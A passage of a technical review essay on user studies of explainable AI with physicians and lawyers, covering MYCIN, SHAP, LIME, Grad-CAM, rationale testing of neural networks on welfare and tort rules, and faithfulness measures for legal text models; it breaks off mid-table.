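# User studies of how domain experts experience explanations of AI decisions, and whether experts and systems benefit

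## What explanation studies with experts examine

Explainable AI research develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work is aimed at domain experts such as physicians, judges and lawyers, who are trained in the field where the decision is made but usually not in machine learning. A decision system is software that recommends or makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or a legal outcome. Researchers run user studies to find out what the system's explanations are useful for. In these studies, they observe, question or test people who use the system or its outputs.

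*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested software that labels a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin and gives a reason in dermatologists' own vocabulary. For a melanoma, the reason might be an irregular network of pigment. In the study, 76 dermatologists worked through 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles with this kind of support, while eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked. The study compared the software with a standard AI system that gave no reasons.

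An explanation might help a dermatologist catch a melanoma she would have missed, or notice that the software is wrong. It might also let her help improve the software. If she sees that the label is based on a ruler lying next to the mole, she can report it so that the developers can repair the model. Either benefit can occur without the other, because an expert can learn a good deal from an explanation even if nobody corrects the model, and a correction that protects future patients may not help the current one.

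Researchers have studied whether explanations help experts far more often than whether they help improve systems. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) sorted 82 user studies by purpose. Fifty were about supporting decisions, and another 24 used explanations to judge whether a system was capable enough. Three were about improving the model, and one was about auditing it.

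### Why a trained classifier needs explaining

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as melanoma or mole, or whether to grant or refuse a loan. Developers collect past cases with known answers rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those answers as often as possible.

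A person can read some models directly. A linear model has one weight per input, and a small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) class these as white-box models in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies. Black-box models either give no access to their internal numbers or are too complex to describe in terms a person could follow. Neural networks, the usual choice for images and text, are black-box models. A network may contain millions of weights, and no single weight represents a feature such as "irregular border", so a developer can print them all and still not know why the network classified a particular mole as melanoma.

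Most explanations in the studies are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 51 used such methods. Because the explanation is computed separately, it can be wrong about how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it is to someone who knows the field. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

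### The forms an explanation takes

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. The commonest method is SHAP, which State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed to legal experts in a case about a bank loan. SHAP gives every input a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is its average output, and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The contributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Roughly, the method gives the model the applicant's inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes when input i is added, and averages that change over every possible order. If the average applicant scores 0.60 and this one scores 0.35, SHAP might assign −0.20 to a late payment, −0.10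 to a short employment history and +0.05 to savings.

LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. For the same applicant, the late payment might have the largest weight towards refusal. The explanation holds only for this application and others very similar to it.

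For images, attribution is usually shown as a heat map laid over the picture. In a chest X-ray that a model has labelled pneumonia, part of one lung might be coloured red. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and found one heat-map method, Grad-CAM, in 20 of them, more than any other. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the output for a category responds to each region in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network that still preserves position. The map shows only location, so the physician has to work out what mattered about the highlighted region.

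The equivalent for text is highlighting passages. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quote a study in which participants checked whether the most and least influential sentences were the ones they had expected. Researchers often call the highlighted passages a rationale, which can also mean the reasons or rule behind a decision.

Lawyers will find explanation by similar past cases more familiar. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes CATO, a program that represents American trade-secret disputes as sets of factors, thirteen favouring each side. In the paper's worked example, the defendant bribed an employee to get the plaintiff's information. The plaintiff had taken security measures, but had also disclosed the information to outsiders, and competitors could have worked it out from the product. An explanation in CATO's style uses past cases to argue that the plaintiff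 should still win. For the disclosure, it cites a case in which security measures outweighed this weakness. For the ease of copying, it cites *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, where the court held that easy duplication did not by itself stop a lemonade recipe from being a trade secret. It also distinguishes a precedent for the defendant, because the plaintiff who lost that case had taken no security measures.

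Bench-Capon considers whether arguments like this could explain machine-learning systems that predict court decisions. One proposal he discusses runs a case-based program alongside the predictor and takes the explanation from that program. Because the program did not make the prediction, its argument may not be faithful to how the predictor reached it.

Some image classifiers work by comparing parts of a new image with prototypes, which are typical examples they learned in training. A shadow on an X-ray, for example, is shown next to the stored shadow it resembles.

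A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank's system would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned 4,000 euros more a year. For an X-ray, the explanation can be a copy of the image edited just enough that the model no longer labels it diseased.

The newest form of explanation is a reason written by a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 produced advice on radiology cases in three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, the five most likely diagnoses in order with a short reason for each, and a chain of thought that set out the steps from the findings to the diagnosis. A chain of thought reads like a colleague thinking aloud, which makes it easy for a physician to check against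 medical knowledge. But the model generates it like any other text, so the stated steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

### MYCIN and what physicians asked for

Explaining a program's decisions was simpler when programs ran on rules that people had written. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, which used if-then rules from medical experts to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of these rules in English: if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

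MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis expanded this into two commands, WHY and HOW, at the start of his work on TEIRESIAS, a program for correcting MYCIN's rules.

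In a sample session given by Scott and colleagues, MYCIN prints a question about whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, then three facts already established about the organism, and then the rule that needs the missing fact. Typing WHY again moves up to the next goal, which is to find the organism's identity. Typing HOW moves down to the source of an established fact. For one fact, the program prints the rule that produced it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" because the physician had entered it. MYCIN can give these explanations because it keeps a tree of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried.

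MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program printed the same rule it had run. But it did not encode the mechanisms that connect a rule's conditions to its conclusion, so a student who did not already know the medicine learned little beyond the rule.

The Stanford group took much of its motivation from a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at M.I.T. Gorry wrote that a program had to explain its actions if experts were to "use and improve" it directly, which would benefit both the experts and the system. He also wrote that experts needed to see the program's steps and facts so that they could correct them.

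Earlier surveys had mostly asked physicians about medical computing in general, rather than whether they wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked what a consultation program would have to do before physicians would accept it. Their 146 respondents were 85 physicians who had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and 61 of the 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians approached by mail (41%). The questionnaire covered which applications physicians would accept, what effects they expected, and what they demanded. The section on demands had 15 statements, whose average ratings could range from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

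Physicians rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions as most important, at 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The demands hardly varied between groups of physicians. Half of the tutorial participants filled in the form again after the tutorial. Their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance was the same.

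Both accuracy statements in Teach and Shortliffe's survey contain the word "never", so a physician who rejects them is declining to demand perfection, which no human consultant offers either. The ratings therefore do not show that physicians prefer explanation to accuracy. The sample was also local and partly self-selected. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The survey recorded what physicians wanted and did not test whether an explanation changes what they decide.

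### Kinds of study and what each can measure

Later researchers have used a wider set of instruments. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 41 were purely quantitative, 10 purely qualitative, and 31 mixed the two.

Interviews are useful when researchers do not yet know the possible answers to a question. State and colleagues collected nine valid questionnaires from experts in law and AI and interviewed six legal professionals about the explanations in their loan case. They analysed the responses with grounded theory, which builds categories from what participants say. Interviews can reveal objections that a questionnaire would not have listed, but six are too few to establish how common those objections are.

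A questionnaire puts the same statements to everyone, "I understand this decision algorithm" for instance, and records agreement on a scale. That captures felt understanding. Rong and colleagues distinguish it from objective understanding, which takes a test: participants predict the model's output for a new case, or alter a case until they think the output will flip. Ratings can also miss differences in content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 respondents had practised with an AI agent that gave no explanations, placebo explanations or actionable ones. Their ratings of satisfaction and of explanatory power did not differ significantly between the groups. (With about thirty people in each, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.)

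In a rating task, the expert judges the explanation itself. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician compared anonymised rationales for matching patients to clinical trials, picked the more useful one or declared a tie, and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and whether its claims trace back to the patient's chart. Such scores come close to measuring plausibility, but they don't measure whether clinicians make better decisions after reading the higher-rated rationale.

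To test whether advice changes how accurately experts diagnose, researchers need a controlled experiment. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of three advice formats or to no advice, gave them all the same 20 cases, and counted correct diagnoses. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups suggests that the advice caused it. Other experiments expose each participant to every condition, which requires fewer people. Rong and colleagues note that this design is popular when participants must have professional expertise. A related design tracks how a single decision changes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered medical licensing questions, read a language model's analysis, and gave reasons for any change of answer.

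According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of explanation studies use non-expert participants. The survey recommends that researchers report objective signs of expertise, such as years of experience, because users' knowledge strongly affects results.

Each outcome also needs its own measurement. Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate it or by observing how often they agree with the system. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. A study that includes cases where the system is wrong can distinguish appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) from overreliance (accepting wrong advice as well). Measuring accuracy requires a known correct answer for each case, and measuring speed requires timing the decisions. *A Comprehensive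 Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found results on trust, understanding and performance were often inconsistent across studies, and attributed this mainly to the variety of evaluation methods.

None of these measurements can show that the system improved. To show that, researchers have to change the model in response to expert feedback and test it again, preferably on new cases. The three model-improvement studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found all come from one group, which let physical therapists give feedback on the features behind a model's assessment of rehabilitation exercises. In the auditing study, health experts inspected a model and could have problematic risk functions removed. Experts can also help before any explanation is shown, by writing cases with researchers that test whether a model has learned each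 condition the decision should depend on.

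## Testing whether a system decides for the right reasons

A model has a sound rationale if its output depends on every condition that should govern the decision, and depends on each in the right way. For example, if a benefit is open to women from the age of 60, the output for an otherwise qualified woman should change at 60 and at no other age. A model with an unsound rationale may still be right nearly every time, because several conditions often support the same answer, and a model that misses one of them can reach that answer from the others.

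### The welfare-benefit experiment

Bench-Capon demonstrated the problem in 1993, in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. The experiment used an invented benefit that covers an elderly person's costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. To qualify, the applicant must:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men);
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
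4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have capital of no more than £3,000;
6. live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated the applicants from these rules, so the correct decision and the reason for it were known in every case. Each applicant had 64 recorded features, 52 of them irrelevant. Three neural networks of different depths trained on 2,400 applicants, and each classified about 99% of new ones correctly, but further tests showed that the networks had not properly learned the age condition or the distance condition.

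This could happen because of how the data was generated. Half of the applicants are eligible. For each of the others, according to *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later guide to the data, the program picks one condition for the applicant to fail and fills in the remaining details at random. Random details meet conditions 2 to 5 together only about 1.4% of the time (3/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10), so an applicant whom the program makes too young almost always fails another condition too. In the 1993 data, ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, and checking only four of the six conditions classified 98.95% of cases correctly. An accuracy of 99% therefore couldn't show whether a network had learned the other two.

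Bench-Capon then generated harder cases, in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy on these fell to between 72% and 77%. Training on such cases raised it to about 98% for the two networks that finished training, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. However, the retrained networks still applied the wrong age limits. They granted the benefit to women from about 45 and to men from about 50, which kept the correct five-year gap between the sexes but was 15 years too low for both.

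### The method, step by step

Nearly thirty years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software and turned its idea into a general method. They compare it to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time with inputs whose correct output they already know. With retraining included, the method has four steps:

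1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary cases. The expert decides whether it is high enough for the model to be worth examining further.
2. Choose the conditions to test, and build a set of cases for each. The expert's knowledge of the field supplies the conditions. In the test set for age, say, every applicant satisfies the other five conditions, so age and sex alone settle the right answer.
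3. Run the model on each test set and compare its outputs with the right answers. The rule from step 2 has already fixed those answers, so the expert has little left to judge.
4. If the model has missed a condition, retrain it on data tailored to the gap and repeat the tests. The expert's knowledge again guides what the new cases should look like.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model, including one whose owner won't reveal its internals. The method doesn't yet include a procedure for constructing the test sets. In the welfare experiment, the researchers took the conditions from the rule that had generated the data, so they didn't have to work them out, which is the hardest part of the expert's job.

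An extended abstract under the same title, also by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, examines the pension-age condition. Networks trained on ordinary data easily passed step 1, classifying 99.79% of ordinary cases correctly, but scored 63.24% on the age test.

The networks' average score of 63.24% on the age test is less than six percentage points above what a program would score by refusing everybody, since 57.5% of the 40,000 applicants in the test are ineligible. A rule that granted the benefit to women from age 25 and to men from age 30 would score 65%. The average covers networks of three depths, none of which scored much above 65%.

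In the retraining data, each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, as in Bench-Capon's harder cases. After retraining, the score on the age test rose to 97.66%, and the output now changed at age 60 for women and 65 for men. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 99.79% to 99.29%. (Steging gives 98.03% in *Responsible AI*, a set of seminar slides, perhaps from a different test set, but the loss is under two points with either figure.) Anyone who compared the two versions only on ordinary accuracy would have chosen the original, even though it did worse on the age test.

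Choosing training cases better raised scores much more than adding cases did. Steging and colleagues ran the experiment with the original 2,400 training cases and again with 50,000. With 2,400 ordinary cases, the networks scored 50% to 53% on the age test, below the score for refusing everybody. On the distance test, where half the applicants are eligible, they scored almost exactly 50%, the same as a program that gives everybody the same answer. Training on 50,000 ordinary cases raised both scores only to between 60% and 67%. But a network with one hidden layer that trained on 2,400 tailored cases scored about 86% on each test.

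Steging and colleagues tested whether the age and distance rules were too hard for networks this small. They removed the noise and the other four conditions, so that only age and distance were left to learn. Networks trained on ordinary data then scored above 98% on both tests. The networks could therefore represent the rules well enough, but in the full problem the ordinary data contained hardly any cases in which those rules made a difference.

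Other kinds of learning program have also missed conditions in this data. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes one, HeRo, that produced readable and highly accurate rules but omitted the contributions condition. The advantage of readable rules is that a reader can spot such an omission. In another project, an expert explained why particular misclassified applicants failed. After six such explanations, the program had very accurate rules, whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold.

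The retraining result has a weakness, because the tailored training cases resemble the test cases. In both, an ineligible applicant fails on a single condition, so the tailored data prepared the network for the test in a way that the original training data had not. The improvement is still real, because the right answers come from the rule and the age cut-offs moved to where the rule puts them. But the retrained network's score is little evidence of how it would perform on cases unlike those in either set.

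### Liability in Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also tried the method on a real rule. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage they caused by an unlawful act if the act is imputable to them and the violated norm exists to protect against that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion. The researchers expressed the whole rule in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the person is liable in 112 of them.

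The test set for imputability varies the three grounds and keeps everything else satisfied. Three grounds, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and only the combination with no ground at all leaves the act not imputable. There are 16 ways to satisfy the rest of the rule, so the set has 128 cases: 112 in which the person is liable and 16 in which the person is not. A model that always answered "liable" would score 87.5%. (The papers' formulas attach the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" to each other's conditions, but the sizes of the test sets match the statute as described here.)

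Networks trained on all possible cases scored 100% or very nearly 100% on every test. In practice nobody has all possible cases, so the researchers also trained networks on 500 cases. The accuracies below are averages over 50 runs.

| Test set | Always "liable" | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 50% | 98.45% | 99.03% | 98.23% |
| Unlawfulness | 66.67% | 92.80% | 95.71% | 92.96% |
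| Imputability | 87.5% | 91.22% | 94.38% | 91.45% |

On imputability, the networks beat the constant answer by only four to seven points. In the three-layer network's output, 1 stands for liable and 0 for not liable. The mean output was 1 for imputable acts, as it should be, but 0.875 for non-imputable acts. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the network wrongly found liability in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, and conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

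These figures are inconsistent. An accuracy of 91.45% on 128 cases means about 117 right answers. If those include all 112 imputable cases, the network also got about 5 of the 16 non-imputable cases right, an error rate of 68% on those cases. An error rate of 87.5% would mean 14 wrong answers out of 16 and an overall accuracy of 89.1%. The figures are still inconsistent if the outputs are treated as graded scores between 0 and 1, because with 0.5 as the dividing line, the scores for 11 wrong answers and 5 right ones can't average more than about 0.84.

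The unlawfulness test has the same problem. For the 56 cases in which the act was lawful, the reported mean output is 0.018, which would be one error, but the reported accuracy of 92.96% implies about twelve. Both means equal whole counts of cases, 1 out of 56 and 14 out of 16, so they may come from a single run instead of an average over 50 runs.

Steging's slides add a third figure for imputability, a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.2582. This measure corrects for unbalanced test sets:

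MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "liable" and "not liable" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones, respectively. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. If a model gets all the imputable cases right, a score of 0.2582 corresponds to little more than one correct answer among the 16.

According to the published numbers, the three-layer network got roughly one, two or five answers out of 16 right. Whichever count is right, it called most non-imputable acts imputable, so the main finding stands. But "largely ignored" is too strong for the two-layer networks, whose accuracy implies that they got about nine of the 16 right.

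The cause is much the same as in the welfare experiment. Of the 912 possible cases without liability, only 16 are decided by imputability alone. A network that never considered imputability would lose less than one percentage point on the ordinary test, and a training set of 500 would contain only four or five cases from which it could learn to do so. The perfect score on imputable acts is also less impressive than it looks, because the networks had apparently seen every liable case in training. According to the paper, the small training set covers 35.35% of the possible cases, or 362, which is exactly 250 cases without liability plus all 112 with it.

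### The right to a fair trial, with imperfect data

Real legal data is scarcer and messier than the data in these experiments. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested how much that matters. They used Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, as their rule. Other researchers had set it out as a hierarchy with help from legal experts, with 32 yes-or-no facts at the bottom, 14 intermediate findings above them, then five issues, and the verdict at the top. The verdict is "violation" only if all five issues are true.

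The team generated 5,000 cases from this hierarchy, half of them violations, and trained a network on them. For each issue, they built a test set in which the other four issues were true and the facts behind that issue varied at random. For the tailored training data, they generated another 5,000 cases, in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100 and averaged over 100 repetitions.

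| Test set | Ordinary training data | Tailored training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The network learned issues 1, 2 and 4 almost perfectly from ordinary data. These are simple: issue 1 depends on a single fact, and issues 2 and 4 each require three facts to be true. The network did less well on issues 3 and 5, which have more complicated structures, and most of the improvement from tailoring was on these two. Its original rationale was much less faulty than in the welfare experiment, so there was less for tailoring to correct. Tailoring also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary cases, whereas it had lowered accuracy in the welfare experiment.

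Steging and colleagues then degraded the training data in three ways, one at a time, and kept the test data clean. First they varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000. Tailored data gave better results at every size, and its advantage was largest when there were few cases, as there usually are in AI and law.

To create inconsistent data, the researchers reversed randomly chosen facts but left the verdicts unchanged, so that some cases contradicted the law. The tailored network did better on ordinary cases when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and it tended to do better on the issue tests up to about 40%. When half of the facts were wrong, neither network did better than chance. To create incomplete data, the researchers replaced facts with 0.5, meaning unknown. The tailored network kept its advantage at every level they tested, until no facts were left.

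The paper acknowledges that the errors in its experiment are not very realistic. Inconsistency in case law often arises because courts change their interpretation, so an old judgment can have correct facts but a verdict that a court would not reach today. Reversing verdicts would imitate this better than reversing facts. The paper also says that missing facts should in practice concern only irrelevant aspects of a case, whereas the experiment removed facts at random.

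The experiment shows that a small tailored dataset is better than a small ordinary one, but it doesn't show that anybody could assemble the tailored one from court records. The researchers could generate as many applications that failed on exactly one issue as they liked. A team with a few hundred real judgments would have to find such applications among them, and there might be very few.

### What SHAP and LIME show about an unsound rationale

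Feature attribution cannot replace special test cases for finding these faults. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, applied SHAP and LIME to networks trained on data with different distributions. Both methods showed which features influenced the decisions and how that influence changed with the training data, but they could not fully expose an unsound rationale.

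According to Steging's slides, 11 of the 12 relevant features in the welfare task had a high impact on the output of the network trained on ordinary data. The exception was the applicant's gender. After the network was retrained on tailored data, all 12 did.

The network scored 63% on the age test, but someone who saw only the first result would have little reason for concern. The network was 99.79% accurate and seemed to be using the right features. Its low score for gender has an innocent explanation, since gender only makes a difference to applicants aged between 60 and 64.

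Attribution missed the fault because it measures how much a feature matters, not how the model uses it. Age would get a large score whether the network's cut-off was 60 or 25. The rule treats distance in opposite ways for in-patients and out-patients, but distance could also score high whether the network got that reversal right, got it wrong, or put the threshold at 40 miles.

SHAP and LIME are better at detecting when a model uses something it should not. Their charts of scores can show that a network gives a lot of weight to a noise feature, or to the ruler next to a mole. Bench-Capon's 1993 network had this kind of fault, treating two of the irrelevant features as more significant than sex, distance or patient status. The charts are therefore good evidence of a problem when they show such a fault, but only weak evidence that there is no problem when they don't.

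An analyst could learn more from attribution by plotting the scores for age against the ages of many applicants, which might reveal a misplaced cut-off. But the analyst would have to know that the change belongs at 60 and 65, as they would for the age test. The user studies in later sections mostly give experts explanations of individual cases, where a wrong cut-off would be much harder to notice.

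### Where experts cannot supply the whole rule

The data in all of these experiments came from a rule that the researchers knew in full, so they could say for certain when a rationale was unsound. Knowing the full rule also makes the networks unnecessary. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that where full knowledge of the domain is available, a structured representation of it would outperform their networks in accuracy, rationale and explainability. For example, a benefits office with six clear conditions should program them directly.

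The method would be more useful where experts know some of the conditions and the model is supposed to learn the rest from data. Steging's advice for such fields is to "test what you do know". A physician might not be able to write down everything that distinguishes a melanoma from a mole, but could still insist that a ruler in the photograph must not affect the answer. Such partial testing can find faults, but it can't establish that the whole rationale is sound, because a model may pass every test the experts thought of and fail on a condition nobody tested. Even in the welfare experiment, the dedicated tests covered only two of the six conditions.

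The tort experiment treats "violated a rule of unwritten law pertaining to proper social conduct" as a yes-or-no input, although parties in court often argue about whether such a violation occurred. The experiment therefore tests whether a network combines legal findings correctly, but not how anyone arrives at them. Two lawyers who disagreed about the finding would also disagree about the right answer to the test case.

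Steging and colleagues' method is also hard to apply in practice to models that predict the outcomes of real cases, whose accuracy they put at around 80% for European human rights cases. Because these models usually take the text of the judgment as input, somebody would have to write or edit judgments so that a single issue decided each case, without changing anything else the model might respond to. Alternatively, people with legal training could convert real judgments into lists of facts by annotating them by hand, as law students have done for some Article 6 cases. A separate approach uses real judgments and checks which passages a text model relied on.

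No published study appears to have given the method to practising lawyers. A project plan on Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence* page lists "interactive alignment protocols", through which a user could guide a system towards correct knowledge, as an aim, but it reports no results from users. The publications listed on the University of Groningen's *C.C. (Cor) Steging, MSc* page include the experiments described here, a workshop and a thesis, *Designing responsible artificial intelligence*, but none of the titles suggests a user study.

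The group's more recent papers address other problems. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) applies generated test cases to language models, and *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegien, 2025) examines legal cases whose correct label is uncertain. Nobody has yet measured whether a judge or lawyer, starting from a statute and a real system, would choose conditions that expose the system's faults, or how long that would take.

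## Legal experts' judgments of the text a model relied on

Tailored test cases are hard to build for models that read whole judgments, so researchers usually study these models with real cases. They extract the passages that seem to have produced each prediction and ask whether a lawyer would rely on them too. A lawyer can judge whether the passages are good reasons, but not whether the model used them.

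### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a model reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In one case, a court in Moscow took ten years to decide the applicant's simple claim, and the model predicts a violation of the right to a fair trial. If the model has only learned that cases from Moscow tend to end in violations, an explanation that highlights "Moscow" is faithful, but no lawyer would accept it as a reason. If a second program, trained on lawyers' explanations, writes that ten years was too long, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the delay had almost no effect on the model's prediction.

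In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that people can't rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Lawyers' ratings of a model's explanations therefore measure how plausible the explanations are.

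Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and do better at their task. Yet those words would have had nothing to do with the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model is correct.

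### Measuring faithfulness by deleting text

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting part of the text and running the model again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets in which people marked the supporting passages, proposed two measures of this kind. Sufficiency is how well the extracted passages alone preserve the model's confidence in its prediction. Comprehensiveness is how far that confidence falls when the passages are removed.

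Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use versions that take a blank text as the baseline. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted outcome given the full text, p(r) its probability given only the extracted passages, and p(x∖r) its probability given everything else. Then:

Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

Comp(r) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r))

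NormSuff(r) = (Suff(r) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

NormComp(r) = Comp(r) / (1 − Suff(0))

Suff(0) is the sufficiency of the blank text. In the Moscow case, suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.50 on a blank one. Suff(0) is then 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, and the denominator of both normalised scores is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the word "Moscow" alone gives a probability of 0.80, its sufficiency is 0.90 and its normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75. If the text without "Moscow" gives 0.70, comprehensiveness is 0.20 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The table shows the same calculation for the passage about the delay.

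| Passage | Probability from passage alone | Probability without passage | NormSuff | NormComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moscow" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The ten-year delay | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The passage that a lawyer would reject scores higher on both measures, which is correct because it is the passage the model used.

A weakness of the measures is that the model's confidence may change simply because a text with words removed doesn't look like anything it saw in training. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much this allows scores to be manipulated. They wrapped a model in a program that detects cut inputs and then outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89 while the model's accuracy on whole reviews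 stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when a method has been designed to achieve it.

### Ten human rights cases

Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the data. An earlier dataset, from 2019, labelled 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 of them were. Most of the others were inadmissible applications, which the Court rejects without considering whether anyone's rights were violated. In the rest, the Court had found a violation, but its recorded conclusion lacked the keywords the dataset's creators had searched for. A 2021 dataset had the same faults in only 40 of 1,045 cases. A model trained on the 2019 labels could do well by learning to recognise inadmissible applications, and a lawyer would then be unable to find its reasons for classifying a case as a non-violation.

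The new dataset contains 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The researchers used a balanced selection of these cases to train a classifier based on LEGAL-BERT, a language model already trained on legal texts. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. F1 combines the proportion of a model's positive answers that are right with the proportion of actual positives it finds.

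They then extracted passages with two methods. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) gives every word a value between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly it is masked in the classifier's input. It adjusts these values until the unmasked words support the prediction and the masked ones do not, with penalties for selecting too much text or isolated words. ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction) runs seven scoring methods, including LIME and random scoring, and tries passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the passage that changes the classifier's output most when masked.

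In the main evaluation, two lawyers worked on ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which article had been violated, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then judged 30 sets of passages, one from Expert A, one from MaRC and one from ISR for each case, without seeing the surrounding text. Expert B decided whether each set as a whole supported a violation, and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

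| Measure | Random passages | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
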